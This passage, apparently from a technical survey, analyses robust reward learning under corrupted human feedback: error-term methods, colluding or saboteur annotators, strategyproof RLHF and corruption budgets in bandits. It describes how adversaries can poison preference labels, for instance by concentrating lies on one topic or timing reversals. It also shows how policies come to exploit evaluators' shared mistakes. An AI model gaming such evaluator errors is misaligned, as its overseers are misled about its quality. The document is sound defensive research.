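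Both methods have to evaluate every possible combination of policies, which is infeasible. A third method computes a weaker solution, a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. This method keeps the √ε rate, but one term in its running time is (nd)^(ln(1/ε)), or about 40 billion for two agents, 100 features and 1% contamination. Nika and colleagues report no experiments and list testing among the next steps.

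### Giving each comparison its own error term

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, took a more practical route. Their method, R³M, adds an error term δᵢ to the Bradley–Terry formula for each comparison i:

P(preferred response beats rejected response) = σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + δᵢ)

A large positive δᵢ explains why someone chose a response with a much lower reward. If every comparison could have any error term for free, the reward would explain nothing. R³M therefore penalises their total size and minimises

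(1/n) · Σ −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) + δᵢ) + λ · Σ |δᵢ|

over both the reward model and the error terms, where n is the number of comparisons. A penalty on absolute size tends to set most terms to exactly zero, which suits data in which only a few labels are wrong.

For a given reward model, the best error term has a simple formula. Let m be the margin by which the model scores the preferred response above the rejected one, and let w = nλ be the weight of the penalty relative to the loss on a single comparison. Then

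δᵢ = max(ln(1/w − 1) − m, 0)

At w = 0.2, the threshold ln(1/w − 1) is 1.39. Comparisons with a larger margin have no error term and count as usual. For the others, the error term makes up the difference between the margin and the threshold, which caps the comparison's pull on the reward model at 0.2. In an ordinary fit, a label that contradicts the model by a margin of 5 has a pull of 0.99. R³M thus limits the influence of surprising labels instead of deleting them, as trimming does. It adds negligible computation and doesn't require a value for ε, but it does require choosing λ.

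The guarantee assumes a single decision, a finite list of prompts and responses, and at most s comparisons with non-zero error terms, each of bounded size. With n comparisons and K prompt–response combinations, the average squared error in the reward differences is at most a constant times (s + K)/n. If the number of corrupted comparisons grows more slowly than the dataset, the error vanishes as n grows. If they make up a fixed share ε of the dataset, then s = εn and the bound on the squared error stays of order ε, which allows an error of order √ε.

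The theorem sets λ = 1/n, which makes w equal to 1. Increasing δᵢ from zero then always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so every error term is zero and R³M is identical to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The theorem therefore shows that the ordinary fit already tolerates a few bounded errors, but not that R³M improves on it. Evidence for using R³M with a smaller w has to come from experiments.

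### What the experiments tested

Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper) for up to 2 million time steps, with ten random seeds each. A program generated the preference labels from the true reward and then introduced errors. They reported returns as a share of the return from training on the true reward.

The harshest test reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward differences, where a mistake does the most damage. The lowest setting reversed 6.25% of labels, which implies 12.5% and 25% for the other two settings.

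| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, standard → R³M | Ant, standard → R³M | Hopper, standard → R³M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.19 → 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

R³M did better in eight of the nine cases, but the differences were often smaller than the variation between seeds. At 25%, both methods lost about three quarters or more of the return.

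Some of the larger gains came in a test with noisier answers, where Ant's return rose from 0.67 to 0.85 at the middle noise level. But those answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with all rewards divided by a constant, so they are not corrupt in the robust-statistics sense. A standard fit would recover the right ranking from enough of them. The gain must therefore come from something other than resistance to corruption, such as steadier learning from limited data.

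For language tasks, Bukharin and colleagues added the same error terms to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This needs only a change of notation because DPO expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023, on the Reddit summaries and on more than 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet judged the responses to 800 test prompts per task. R³M won 64.1% of dialogue comparisons against the model before preference training, while standard DPO won 59.9%. For summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are plausible but not large. Training once, discarding the pairs that looked doubtful under the first model, and training again did slightly better on summaries, at 62.6%, but took twice the computation.

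In these runs, 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons had a positive error term. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain bad labels, and Claude 3 disagreed more often with the labels that R³M had flagged. The percentages depend on the penalty λ, and a higher λ would have lowered them on the same data, so they are not estimates of ε. A label can also get a positive error term because the reward model is wrong, or because the labeller noticed something that both the reward model and Claude 3 missed.

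The 2025 and 2026 work on robust preference optimisation, described earlier, mostly deals with particular kinds of error: random flips, the systematic mistakes of other models, or a limited number of label reversals chosen by an attacker. These methods protect the training loss from bad labels, but they cannot make up for missing coverage, to which DPO is especially sensitive. Training can move a policy towards responses that were rare in the labelled data.

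## Annotators who are unreliable, colluding or all mistaken together

One unreliable annotator can contribute hundreds of bad judgments to a preference dataset. A *Byzantine annotator* is one whose answers may be arbitrary. Such an annotator may guess, reverse every judgment or coordinate with others to do the most harm.

The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where several machines must agree even though some are faulty. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that a system generally needs at least 3n + 1 processors to withstand n faulty ones that send conflicting information. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold this as a story about generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger on whether to attack. Some generals are traitors who "may do anything they wish". If messages are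 unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group.

That threshold does not apply to annotation, because it arises from a traitor's ability to tell different generals different things, and annotators all report to one developer. Annotators' opinions can still be combined as the generals combine theirs, by majority vote, or by taking the median if the opinions are numbers. Lamport and colleagues remark that a few traitors can swing the vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither plan is bad in that case. But annotators may also split evenly because a serious error is hard to spot, and then the outcome matters a great deal.

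### What changes when the unit is a person

If all annotators label the same number of comparisons and a tenth of them are Byzantine, at most a tenth of the comparisons are corrupt. Theorems for strong contamination at ε = 0.1 then apply, and they allow for collusion. But they assume a limit only on the overall share of bad labels, and a few annotators can easily concentrate their bad labels on one subject.

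Suppose a developer employs 40 annotators, as many as the InstructGPT project hired, and sends every medical question to the three with medical training. If two of those three collude, they can decide every majority vote on medicine, though they make up only 5% of the workforce. Random assignment makes collusion less effective. If four of the 40 annotators collude and each question goes to three annotators drawn at random, the colluders hold a majority on only 2.2% of questions.

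Knowing who gave each label also helps the learner. A single wrong label looks like any other unpopular label, but an annotator who is often wrong leaves a pattern across many prompts.

### Nine annotators

Suppose nine people judge the same pair of responses, and each is independently wrong 30% of the time. The majority is wrong if at least five of them err:

Σ C(9, j) · 0.3ʲ · 0.7⁹⁻ʲ, summed over j = 5 to 9, which is 9.9%

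With 25 such people, the figure falls to 1.7%.

Now suppose two of the nine annotators always answer wrongly. The majority is then wrong whenever at least three of the other seven make a mistake, which happens 35.3% of the time. With three annotators who always answer wrongly, the majority is wrong 58% of the time. If fewer than 28.6% of annotators always answer wrongly, hiring more people in the same proportions eventually removes the error. Above that share, wrong votes outnumber right ones on average, so a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

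If all nine annotators make the same mistakes on the same comparisons, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, and adding more annotators who share those mistakes doesn't help. This error rate is slightly lower than with two saboteurs. However, shared mistakes are harder to detect because the votes are unanimous, whereas saboteurs usually cause split votes that the developer can investigate.

### Voting, medians and weights

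Majority voting works well when annotators are equally skilled and err at random. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes this as the method's assumption. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) gives conditions under which no other rule does better on two-way choices. In the main case, annotators must be informative and non-adversarial, and share the same pattern of errors.

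When annotators give scores, the median plays the same role, because it resists a minority of extreme values.

When annotators differ in skill, the best rule for combining their answers gives more weight to the more accurate ones. If both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand and errors are independent, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 at 60% and zero at 50%. At 10% it is −2.2, because reversing that person's answers would make them right 90% of the time. If the developer could identify the two saboteurs among the nine, reversing their answers would give perfect labels.

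Voting on each question separately cannot find these annotators, because it treats a person's answers to different questions as unrelated. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that these answers are often correlated.

### Estimating who is reliable

A common approach adds a trust value tₖ for each annotator k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(tₖ · (r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

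An annotator with t = 1 follows the usual formula, one with t = 0 guesses, and one with t = −1 has reversed preferences. If an ideal annotator prefers y₁ in a given pair 70% of the time, an annotator with t = 0.5 prefers it 60% of the time and one with t = −1 prefers it 30% of the time.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and trust values together, without using questions with known answers. Their algorithm alternates between raising the trust of annotators who tend to prefer the item with the higher current reward and refitting the rewards using the current trust values. Each round makes the recorded answers at least as probable as before, but the algorithm may not reach the best possible fit.

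*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to train policies. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a neural reward model and one trust value per annotator. Annotators can label entirely different pairs because all their labels train the same reward model.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Three saboteurs and one honest annotator therefore produce the same data as three honest annotators and one saboteur would if the true reward were reversed. No analysis of the labels alone can tell the two cases apart, and choosing wrongly trains the policy to do the opposite of what the developer wants.

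TriTrust-PBRL resolves the ambiguity by majority. Training starts with a reward model that scores everything equally and with equal trust in every annotator, so the larger side determines the direction of the first update, and later updates reinforce it. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one saboteur, the method always found the correct direction, but it never did with one reliable annotator and three saboteurs. Starting from a large random reward model instead gave the correct direction in only 36% of runs with a reliable majority, because the random ranking influenced trust before the labels could correct the ranking.

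The method recovered the right direction about 99% of the time in panels of ten whenever reliable annotators outnumbered saboteurs. Guessers count for neither side, so three reliable annotators can be enough against two saboteurs and five guessers.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots with three reliable annotators and one saboteur, all played by programs. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. PEBBLE, the standard method they built on, stayed near zero. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing one of three guessers with a saboteur raised the return from 263 to 533, because their method could reverse the saboteur's labels but learn nothing from a guesser's.

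These gains depend on each person having one fixed level of reliability. A saboteur can exploit this assumption by lying only about medicine. If medical questions make up 2% of the work and the saboteur answers everything else correctly, their overall accuracy is 98%. Under the weighting rule above, their vote counts for 3.9, compared with 0.85 for an annotator who is right 70% of the time. On medical questions, the saboteur can outvote four honest annotators of that kind, which would be impossible if all votes counted equally. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work.

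Developers can also test annotators directly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users responses from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model. This assumes that people who can tell the two models apart can also judge other responses. A user who is persuaded by the better model's mistakes may still pass the test.

### When saboteurs outnumber honest annotators

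If most annotators are hostile, a developer needs some information from outside the group. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains that hostile raters can copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items. Both groups then look equally consistent, and only someone who knows the quality of a few items can tell which one is honest.

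Steinhardt and colleagues study a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. Each rater gets a random selection, and two raters seldom see the same items, so an algorithm has to infer the list of items each rater would put at the top. It looks for a set of lists that matches the ratings and contains few distinct patterns. Reliable raters roughly agree, so their lists form one large group. If they make up 40% of raters, at most two separate groups of that size can exist. The manager then rates some items personally and combines the lists that agree best with those ratings.

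The number of ratings needed from each rater and from the manager does not grow with the number of raters, but it can still be large. Suppose h is the share of raters who are reliable, b is the share of items the manager wants to keep, and τ is the acceptable loss in those items' average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rater must then supply on the order of 1/(b·h³·τ⁴) ratings, and the manager on the order of ln(1/(h·b·τ))/(b·τ²). For h = 0.4 and b = τ = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is about 1.6 million ratings from each rater and 5,500 from the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues say that raters probably don't need to supply this many.

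*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the idea to many other learning problems. Like the methods for corrupt majorities mentioned earlier, its algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers. The number of verified data points needed to choose among m candidates grows only as ln m. The method works because false data either resembles the honest data and does little damage, or differs enough to form a separate cluster.

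The best candidate may still be inaccurate. When a share h of the data is honest, the error in an estimated mean is of order 1/√h standard deviations, ignoring logarithmic factors. For h = 20%, 1/√h is about 2.2. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that this inaccuracy carries over to any answer selected using the verified points. Both approaches also require the trusted judgments to be right, at least on average.

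### Annotators who want to steer the result

Some annotators misreport because they want the policy to suit them. Unlike saboteurs, they have goals of their own, so a developer may be able to remove their reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators, each with their own reward function. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across the annotators. A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

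One of their examples has two annotators and two responses. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about sources. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both annotators are honest, the learner chooses A, which has an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.375 for B. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike sources as much as they like brevity, A appears to give them a reward of 0. Its apparent average falls to 0.25, and the learner chooses B. The lie raises the first annotator's actual reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the second's from 0.5 to 0.

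Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators.

The proof uses a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, in which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. A rule that follows one voter does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and a rule limited to two options does badly when nobody values either of them.

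They avoid this result by assuming that a policy can adjust the average level of each feature without affecting the others. The best level of a feature then depends only on the weight that the learner gives it, so the learner can use the median of the annotators' weights. Suppose three annotators' weights for sources are 0, 0.4 and 1. The first annotator wants a median below 0.4, but reporting −1 would leave it unchanged. That annotator can change the median only by reporting more than 0.4, which would raise it.

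The full mechanism, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, builds a separate confidence set for each annotator's weights and applies the pessimism described earlier to the medians consistent with those sets. An annotator can still gain slightly by lying because the estimates are imperfect, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), with d features and n comparisons per annotator. The gain also depends on how well each annotator's comparisons cover every possible policy, since a lie could push the learner towards any of them.

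The restriction on policies is hard to meet. A response usually cannot become more detailed without becoming longer, and the choice between A and B above also violates the restriction. The bound on the suboptimality gap also takes a lot of data to make small. It has one term of order √(d/k) and another of order k·√(d/n), multiplied by a coverage factor. If the constants and the coverage factor were 1, bringing each term down to 0.1 with 100 features would take 10,000 annotators and a trillion comparisons from each.

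### When the same response fools everyone

The strategic model defines an annotator's true preference as whatever they sincerely prefer. An annotator who prefers a response because they missed its error is therefore reporting truthfully, and no incentive for honesty will change their answer.

Adding more people doesn't help either, as a result about juries shows. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors are each right more than half the time, and err independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors usually see the same evidence, which can be misleading. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and hears ten jurors vote for acquittal should expect the eleventh to do the same, so the votes are not independent. Dietrich and List prove that as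 the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

Annotators base their judgments on the response itself. Suppose that 10% of comparisons are misleading, meaning that a careful reader would choose the worse response, and that each annotator independently agrees with the careful reader 70% of the time.

| Annotators | Majority wrong on ordinary comparisons | Majority wrong on misleading comparisons | Majority wrong overall |
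|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 34% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 90.1% | 17.9% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 10% |

A larger panel of annotators is more accurate overall but more often wrong about misleading responses. Its remaining errors are all on these responses, which a policy can learn to produce.

AI evaluators can also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. The best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. A majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

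None of the remedies above corrects a mistake that annotators share. A majority vote or a median reproduces it. Reliability estimation gives high trust to annotators who make the mistake and low trust to anyone who regularly notices it, because that person disagrees with the others. Steinhardt and colleagues explicitly assume that reliable raters err independently, and trusted labels do not help if the person who supplies them is misled by the same response. Some models do allow for shared biases. For example, Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, which estimates how much features such as an item's position on the screen sway people's choices, but someone has to list those features in advance.

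Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the annotators share, because they may all give the same label. Nine people who overlook the same bug in a program give the same labels as nine who correctly approve a good one. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that taking majority votes raised agreement between people and language models, but warns that the labels did not necessarily become more accurate. To find the bug, someone needs evidence that the nine did not have, for example from running the program.

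## Corruption budgets when feedback is collected during training

In online learning, theorists limit the total amount of corruption rather than the corrupt share ε of a dataset, because there is no finished dataset. In each of T rounds, the learner acts and receives a reward, and an adversary may alter the reward or what happens after the action. These alterations may add up to at most C, the *corruption budget*, over all rounds. For example, changing a hundred rewards from 1 to 0 uses 100 of this budget. The adversary may spread the changes evenly or make them all at the start.

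### Corrupted bandits

In a *bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among K actions with unknown average rewards and sees a reward only for the action it chose. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the version with a corruption budget. One of its examples is a website that learns which advertisements people click on. A competitor's bots can make an advertisement look unpopular by searching for the terms that trigger it and never clicking. The model also covers corruption that isn't malicious, such as building work that makes a good restaurant unpleasant for a while.

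A standard method, active arm elimination, tries the actions in turn and permanently drops an action once its average reward is below another's by more than the sum of their two error margins. An action's error margin is about √(ln(2KT/q)/n) after n tries, where q is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose people click on advertisement A 90% of the time and on B 50% of the time, with T = 10,000 and q = 5%. If an adversary hides every click on A, the learner drops A after about 218 tries of each. By then the adversary has hidden about 196 clicks. The learner then loses an average of 0.4 clicks in nearly every remaining round, for a total loss of about 3,900. In a run ten times as long, the adversary hides about 230 clicks and the learner loses almost 40,000. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) repeats the warning for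 this method and for UCB, another standard method, which chooses the action with the highest plausible reward.

If the learner knows C, it can allow for the corruption by adding C/n to each error margin, because a total corruption of C can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n. With these wider margins, the learner very probably keeps the best action, but it eliminates the others more slowly, even when no rewards are corrupted.

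Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme remove the need to know C by running about log₂ T copies of the elimination method. In each round, the learner picks one copy at random, choosing copy ℓ with probability about 2^(−ℓ). If C = 64, the sixth copy acts in one round out of 64 and encounters one unit of corruption on average, which barely affects it. The copies chosen more often learn quickly but are vulnerable to corruption. Whenever a rarer copy drops an action, all the more frequent ones must drop it too, which eventually corrects their mistakes. The resulting regret bound multiplies C by the number of actions and divides it by the reward gap between the best action and each of the others.

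The method of Gupta and colleagues never permanently drops an action. It tries each one at a rate that depends on how much worse it seems than the best action, so a good action can recover from early corruption. As a result, the corruption term is no longer divided by the gap.

No method can remove the dependence on C. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 in reward on average.

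### Corrupted environments and an unknown budget

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to reinforcement learning, where each round is an episode of several decisions. The adversary can corrupt both the rewards and the transitions (what each decision leads to), and C is the number of corrupted episodes. If we leave out the size of the environment and the length of an episode, the regret bound grows as (1 + C)√T + C².

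*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) reduced the regret bound to √T + C² and measured corruption by the size of the changes instead of the number of episodes affected. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) improved the bound to √T + C, which matches the known lower bound. None of the three methods requires C as an input.

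The table gives the value of each bound for T = 10,000, with all other factors set to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 10,000, so a larger bound is uninformative.

| Total corruption C | Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 200 | 110 |
| 50 | 7,600 | 2,600 | 150 |
| 100 | 20,100 | 10,100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 million | 1 million | 1,100 |

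The C² term in Chen and colleagues' bound comes from corrupted transitions. If an adversary corrupts only rewards and must act before it sees the learner's policy for the episode, the bound also becomes √T + C. Language models meet the first condition because their transitions are known. However, the algorithm requires too much computation to be practical.

Wei and colleagues run several copies of a learner, each tuned to a different guess about C. The lowest guess is about √T, since the bound contains √T anyway. With T = 10,000, the guesses might be 128, 256, 512 and so on. The first copy acts in slightly more than half of the rounds, the second in a quarter and the third in an eighth. If a copy's guess is right, it encounters only about 64 units of corruption in the rounds where it acts, so it can be much less cautious than if it acted in every round.

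The algorithm keeps comparing the copies' reward per round. If a copy earns clearly less than one with a higher guess, its guess was too low, so the algorithm discards it and restarts with the next guess as the lowest. If the true total corruption is 400, for example, the copies with guesses of 128 and 256 may fail, but the copy with a guess of 512 encounters only about 50 units and keeps its guarantee.

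The result is weaker when actions have features and the available actions change from round to round, as they do when a model answers different prompts. A practical algorithm then achieves a bound of √T + √(T · Σcₜ²), where cₜ is the corruption in round t. Wei and colleagues also have a method that achieves √T + C in this setting, where C is the total corruption, but it is computationally infeasible. If 100 of 10,000 rounds have an error of 1, the corruption adds 1,000 to the first bound and 100 to the second.

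### Adversaries that act before or after the choice

These theorems allow errors that depend on the policy. The adversary in the 2018 bandit model knows every past choice and reward, and the probability of each action in the current round. The adversary in the reinforcement learning model of Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues sees the learner's randomised policy before deciding whether to corrupt the episode. Either adversary can aim its errors at whatever the policy is currently learning, subject only to a fixed limit on total corruption.

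Both of these adversaries must act before the learner draws its action. The literature calls them *weak*, and calls an adversary *strong* if it can wait until it has seen the action. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, showed that this difference in timing is equivalent to a difference in how one counts corruption. Let εₜ(a) be the error that the adversary plans for action a in round t, and let aₜ be the action that the learner takes. The two totals are

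C∞ = Σ maxₐ |εₜ(a)| (the adversary acts before the choice)

C = Σ |εₜ(aₜ)| (the adversary acts after the choice)

An adversary that sees the learner's action before corrupting the feedback could have planned its error for each possible action in advance. Only the error planned for the chosen action takes effect, so only that error counts toward the corruption budget. If the adversary acts before the learner chooses, the budget must limit its error on every action the learner might take.

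For rewards that are a weighted sum of d features, Liu and colleagues give optimal bounds of d√T + √d · C∞ and d√T + dC. With 100 features, one unit of C∞ can add about 10 to the first bound, and one unit of C can add about 100 to the second. Either bound may be smaller, because C is never larger than C∞ and can be much smaller. A learner has to randomise to benefit from the first bound, because if its next action is predictable, the adversary can put all its error on that action, which makes C equal to C∞.

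Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why waiting helps an adversary when the true rewards also change from round to round. Suppose the learner takes an action only 1% of the time. Standard methods multiply the reward they observe for it by 100 to make up for the rounds in which they did not observe it. A strong adversary does nothing until the learner takes this action, and then each unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 100. A weak adversary would have to corrupt about 100 rounds to affect one observation. Di and Gu designed an estimator that does not rely on these multipliers and proved a regret bound of d√T + dC, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm has to know C, and for general sets of actions its computation grows exponentially with d.

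Strong adversaries are also harder to handle when C is unknown. Random turns protect a cautious copy of the learner only if the adversary cannot wait for that copy to act. Di, He and Gu (2024) say in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* that the method of Wei and colleagues does not work against strong adversaries. They cite a proof that no algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data can keep its average regret falling towards zero once a strong adversary's budget exceeds the order of √T. Chen and colleagues also proved their √T + C² bound for strong adversaries, and it is consistent with this limit. At T = 10,000, the bound stops being informative when C is about 100.

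### What one permanent mistake costs

Wei and colleagues define the corruption in round t of a linear bandit as

cₜ = maxₐ |μ(a) − μₜ(a)|

where μ(a) is the true average reward of action a and μₜ(a) is its average after the adversary's changes in that round. The budget C is the sum of cₜ over all rounds. This is the weak adversary's total, C∞, in the notation of Liu and colleagues. For episodes with several decisions, Chen and colleagues take the largest error over all states and actions at each step and add up the steps.

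Suppose evaluators always overrate one bad response by 1, the largest possible error, and judge everything else correctly. Then cₜ is 1 in every round, and after 10,000 rounds C is 10,000. The clean part of the regret bound, √T, is 100. The whole bound is 10,100, more than the learner could lose by choosing the worst response every time.

The maximum covers all responses, so the mistake counts in full in every round, even if the policy has never given the overrated response. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme refine the bound by keeping a separate total for each action. A mistake about one poor action then affects only that action's part of the bound, though that part would still contain 10,000.

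When the permanent error is smaller, the bound is informative but barely improves with more training. If evaluators overrate the response by 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds, C is 1,000 and the bound allows an average loss of 0.11 per round. After a million rounds, it still allows 0.101.

Counting only errors on the responses that the policy actually gives seems to solve this problem. If the policy gives the overrated response 50 times in 10,000 rounds, C is only 50. But this total now depends on the policy, which is what the theorem is meant to control. Suppose response A is worth 0.6 and response B is worth 0.1, but evaluators rate B at 0.9. If the policy gives B in a share s of 10,000 rounds and A in the rest, then:

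- its regret is 5,000s
- the corruption on chosen responses is 8,000s
- the bound √T + C is 100 + 8,000s.

The inequality holds for every s from 0 to 1, so both a policy that avoids B and one that gives only B satisfy it. Training for a higher score pushes s up.

Wei and colleagues' comparison between copies would not reveal the mistake either. It detects copies that earn less observed reward than more cautious ones, but always giving B earns the highest observed reward possible.

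### Flipped comparisons

Di, He and Gu adapted corruption budgets to human comparisons. In a *contextual dueling bandit*, the learner receives a context, such as a prompt, and chooses two responses. A person picks the one they prefer, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model or a similar formula. The adversary sees both responses and the person's true answer, and may reverse the answer. C is the number of reversals. Regret in each round is the sum of how much worse each response is than the best one.

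As in the work of Mandal and colleagues, the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The regret bound is

(d√T + dC)/κ, up to logarithmic factors

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, this curve is nearly flat where people almost all agree, so κ can be tiny. If the reward weights have length at most B, reward differences can reach 2B and 1/κ is at least 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B). That is about 9.5 for B = 1 and 405 for B = 3.

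With ten features, B = 1, 10,000 rounds and all hidden constants set to 1, the clean part of the bound is about 9,500 and each reversed answer adds about 95. The largest possible regret is 40,000, so the bound becomes uninformative at about 320 reversals, or 3.2% of the answers. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound for curves in general. For the logistic curve, a second algorithm removes 1/κ from the term that grows with √T, but not from the corruption term. A strong adversary can wait for comparisons on which almost everyone would agree and reverse those answers, because those reversals distort the inferred reward most.

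The first algorithm fits the reward by weighted logistic regression. Each comparison gets the weight

min(1, α/u)

where u measures how unfamiliar the difference between the two responses is, given the earlier comparisons, and α is smaller when the learner expects more corruption. A single answer about an unfamiliar kind of difference could move the estimate a long way, so it counts for less. As similar comparisons accumulate, u falls and new answers count for more. This limits the damage from a few well-placed lies, but a mistake that evaluators repeat every time eventually gets full weight. In simulations with several kinds of attack, the algorithm had lower regret than existing dueling-bandit methods.

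When C is unknown, the developer has to choose a tolerance in advance. If the number of reversals stays within it, the bound holds with the tolerance in place of C. Otherwise, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret grows no faster than the number of rounds. A tolerance of √T leaves the order of the clean bound unchanged but allows only 100 reversals in 10,000 rounds.

A shared misconception can quickly use up such a tolerance. Suppose evaluators always prefer a response that should lose 70% of its comparisons, so 70% of the answers about it are reversals. If the policy offers that response in half the rounds, C is about 3,500.

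### Several imperfect sources

Developers often collect several judgments of the same output, from people, other models or automatic checks. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, model this with M sources. In each of T episodes, every source compares the policy's output with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal evaluator would prefer the policy's output with probability pₜ*, and source m prefers it with probability pₜᵐ. For each source, the *imperfection budget* ω limits the total difference:

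Σ |pₜᵐ − pₜ*| ≤ ω

Sources may be wrong in different ways, and their errors may depend on everything that has happened so far. Regret here measures how far the policy's win rate against the reference falls below the best policy's, as judged by the ideal evaluator.

If the transitions are known, the regret bound is √(T/M) + ω, multiplied by the number of features. More sources reduce the first term by averaging out random variation, but they leave the second unchanged. With 10,000 episodes and one feature, going from 4 sources to 100 cuts the first term from 50 to 10. The bound then falls from 60 to 20 if ω is 10, but only from 550 to 510 if ω is 500.

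Shi and colleagues also prove that regret must be at least on the order of √(T/M) or ω, whichever is larger. To prove the ω bound, they take two possible outputs, of which the ideal evaluator prefers one to the reference 55% of the time and the other 50% of the time. Every source chooses its labels by tossing a fair coin, so the labels contain no information about which output is better. Over 10,000 episodes, each source's probabilities differ from the ideal ones by at most 500 in total, so ω = 500 is enough. Averaged over the two possibilities for which output is better, the learner picks the worse one half the time, and its regret is 250. Adding sources does not reduce this regret, because their labels are also random.

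Shi and colleagues show that a learner can do much worse if it pools all the labels, treats them as unbiased and prefers outputs that might be very good. Its regret can be of order ω√T, up to a maximum of order T. With 10,000 episodes, ω = 10 and four sources, that is about 1,000, compared with a bound of about 60 for their own algorithm. The proof embeds a corrupted linear bandit in the preference problem, so a lower bound for unweighted bandit methods carries over. Pooling does not help when the sources share a bias. Shi and colleagues' algorithm avoids the extra factor of √T by giving less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about, much as Di and colleagues do.

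The budget ω has to hold for every sequence of policies that training could produce, including those in which later policies depend on earlier labels. Suppose the sources prefer a certain response to the reference 70% of the time, when an ideal evaluator would be indifferent. A policy that always gave this response would accumulate a difference of 0.2 in each episode, so ω must be at least 2,000 for 10,000 episodes, even if the trained policy rarely gives it. The required budget then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Shi and colleagues show that when the budget grows this fast, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per episode falls towards zero.

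## Evaluator errors that become more common as the policy improves its score

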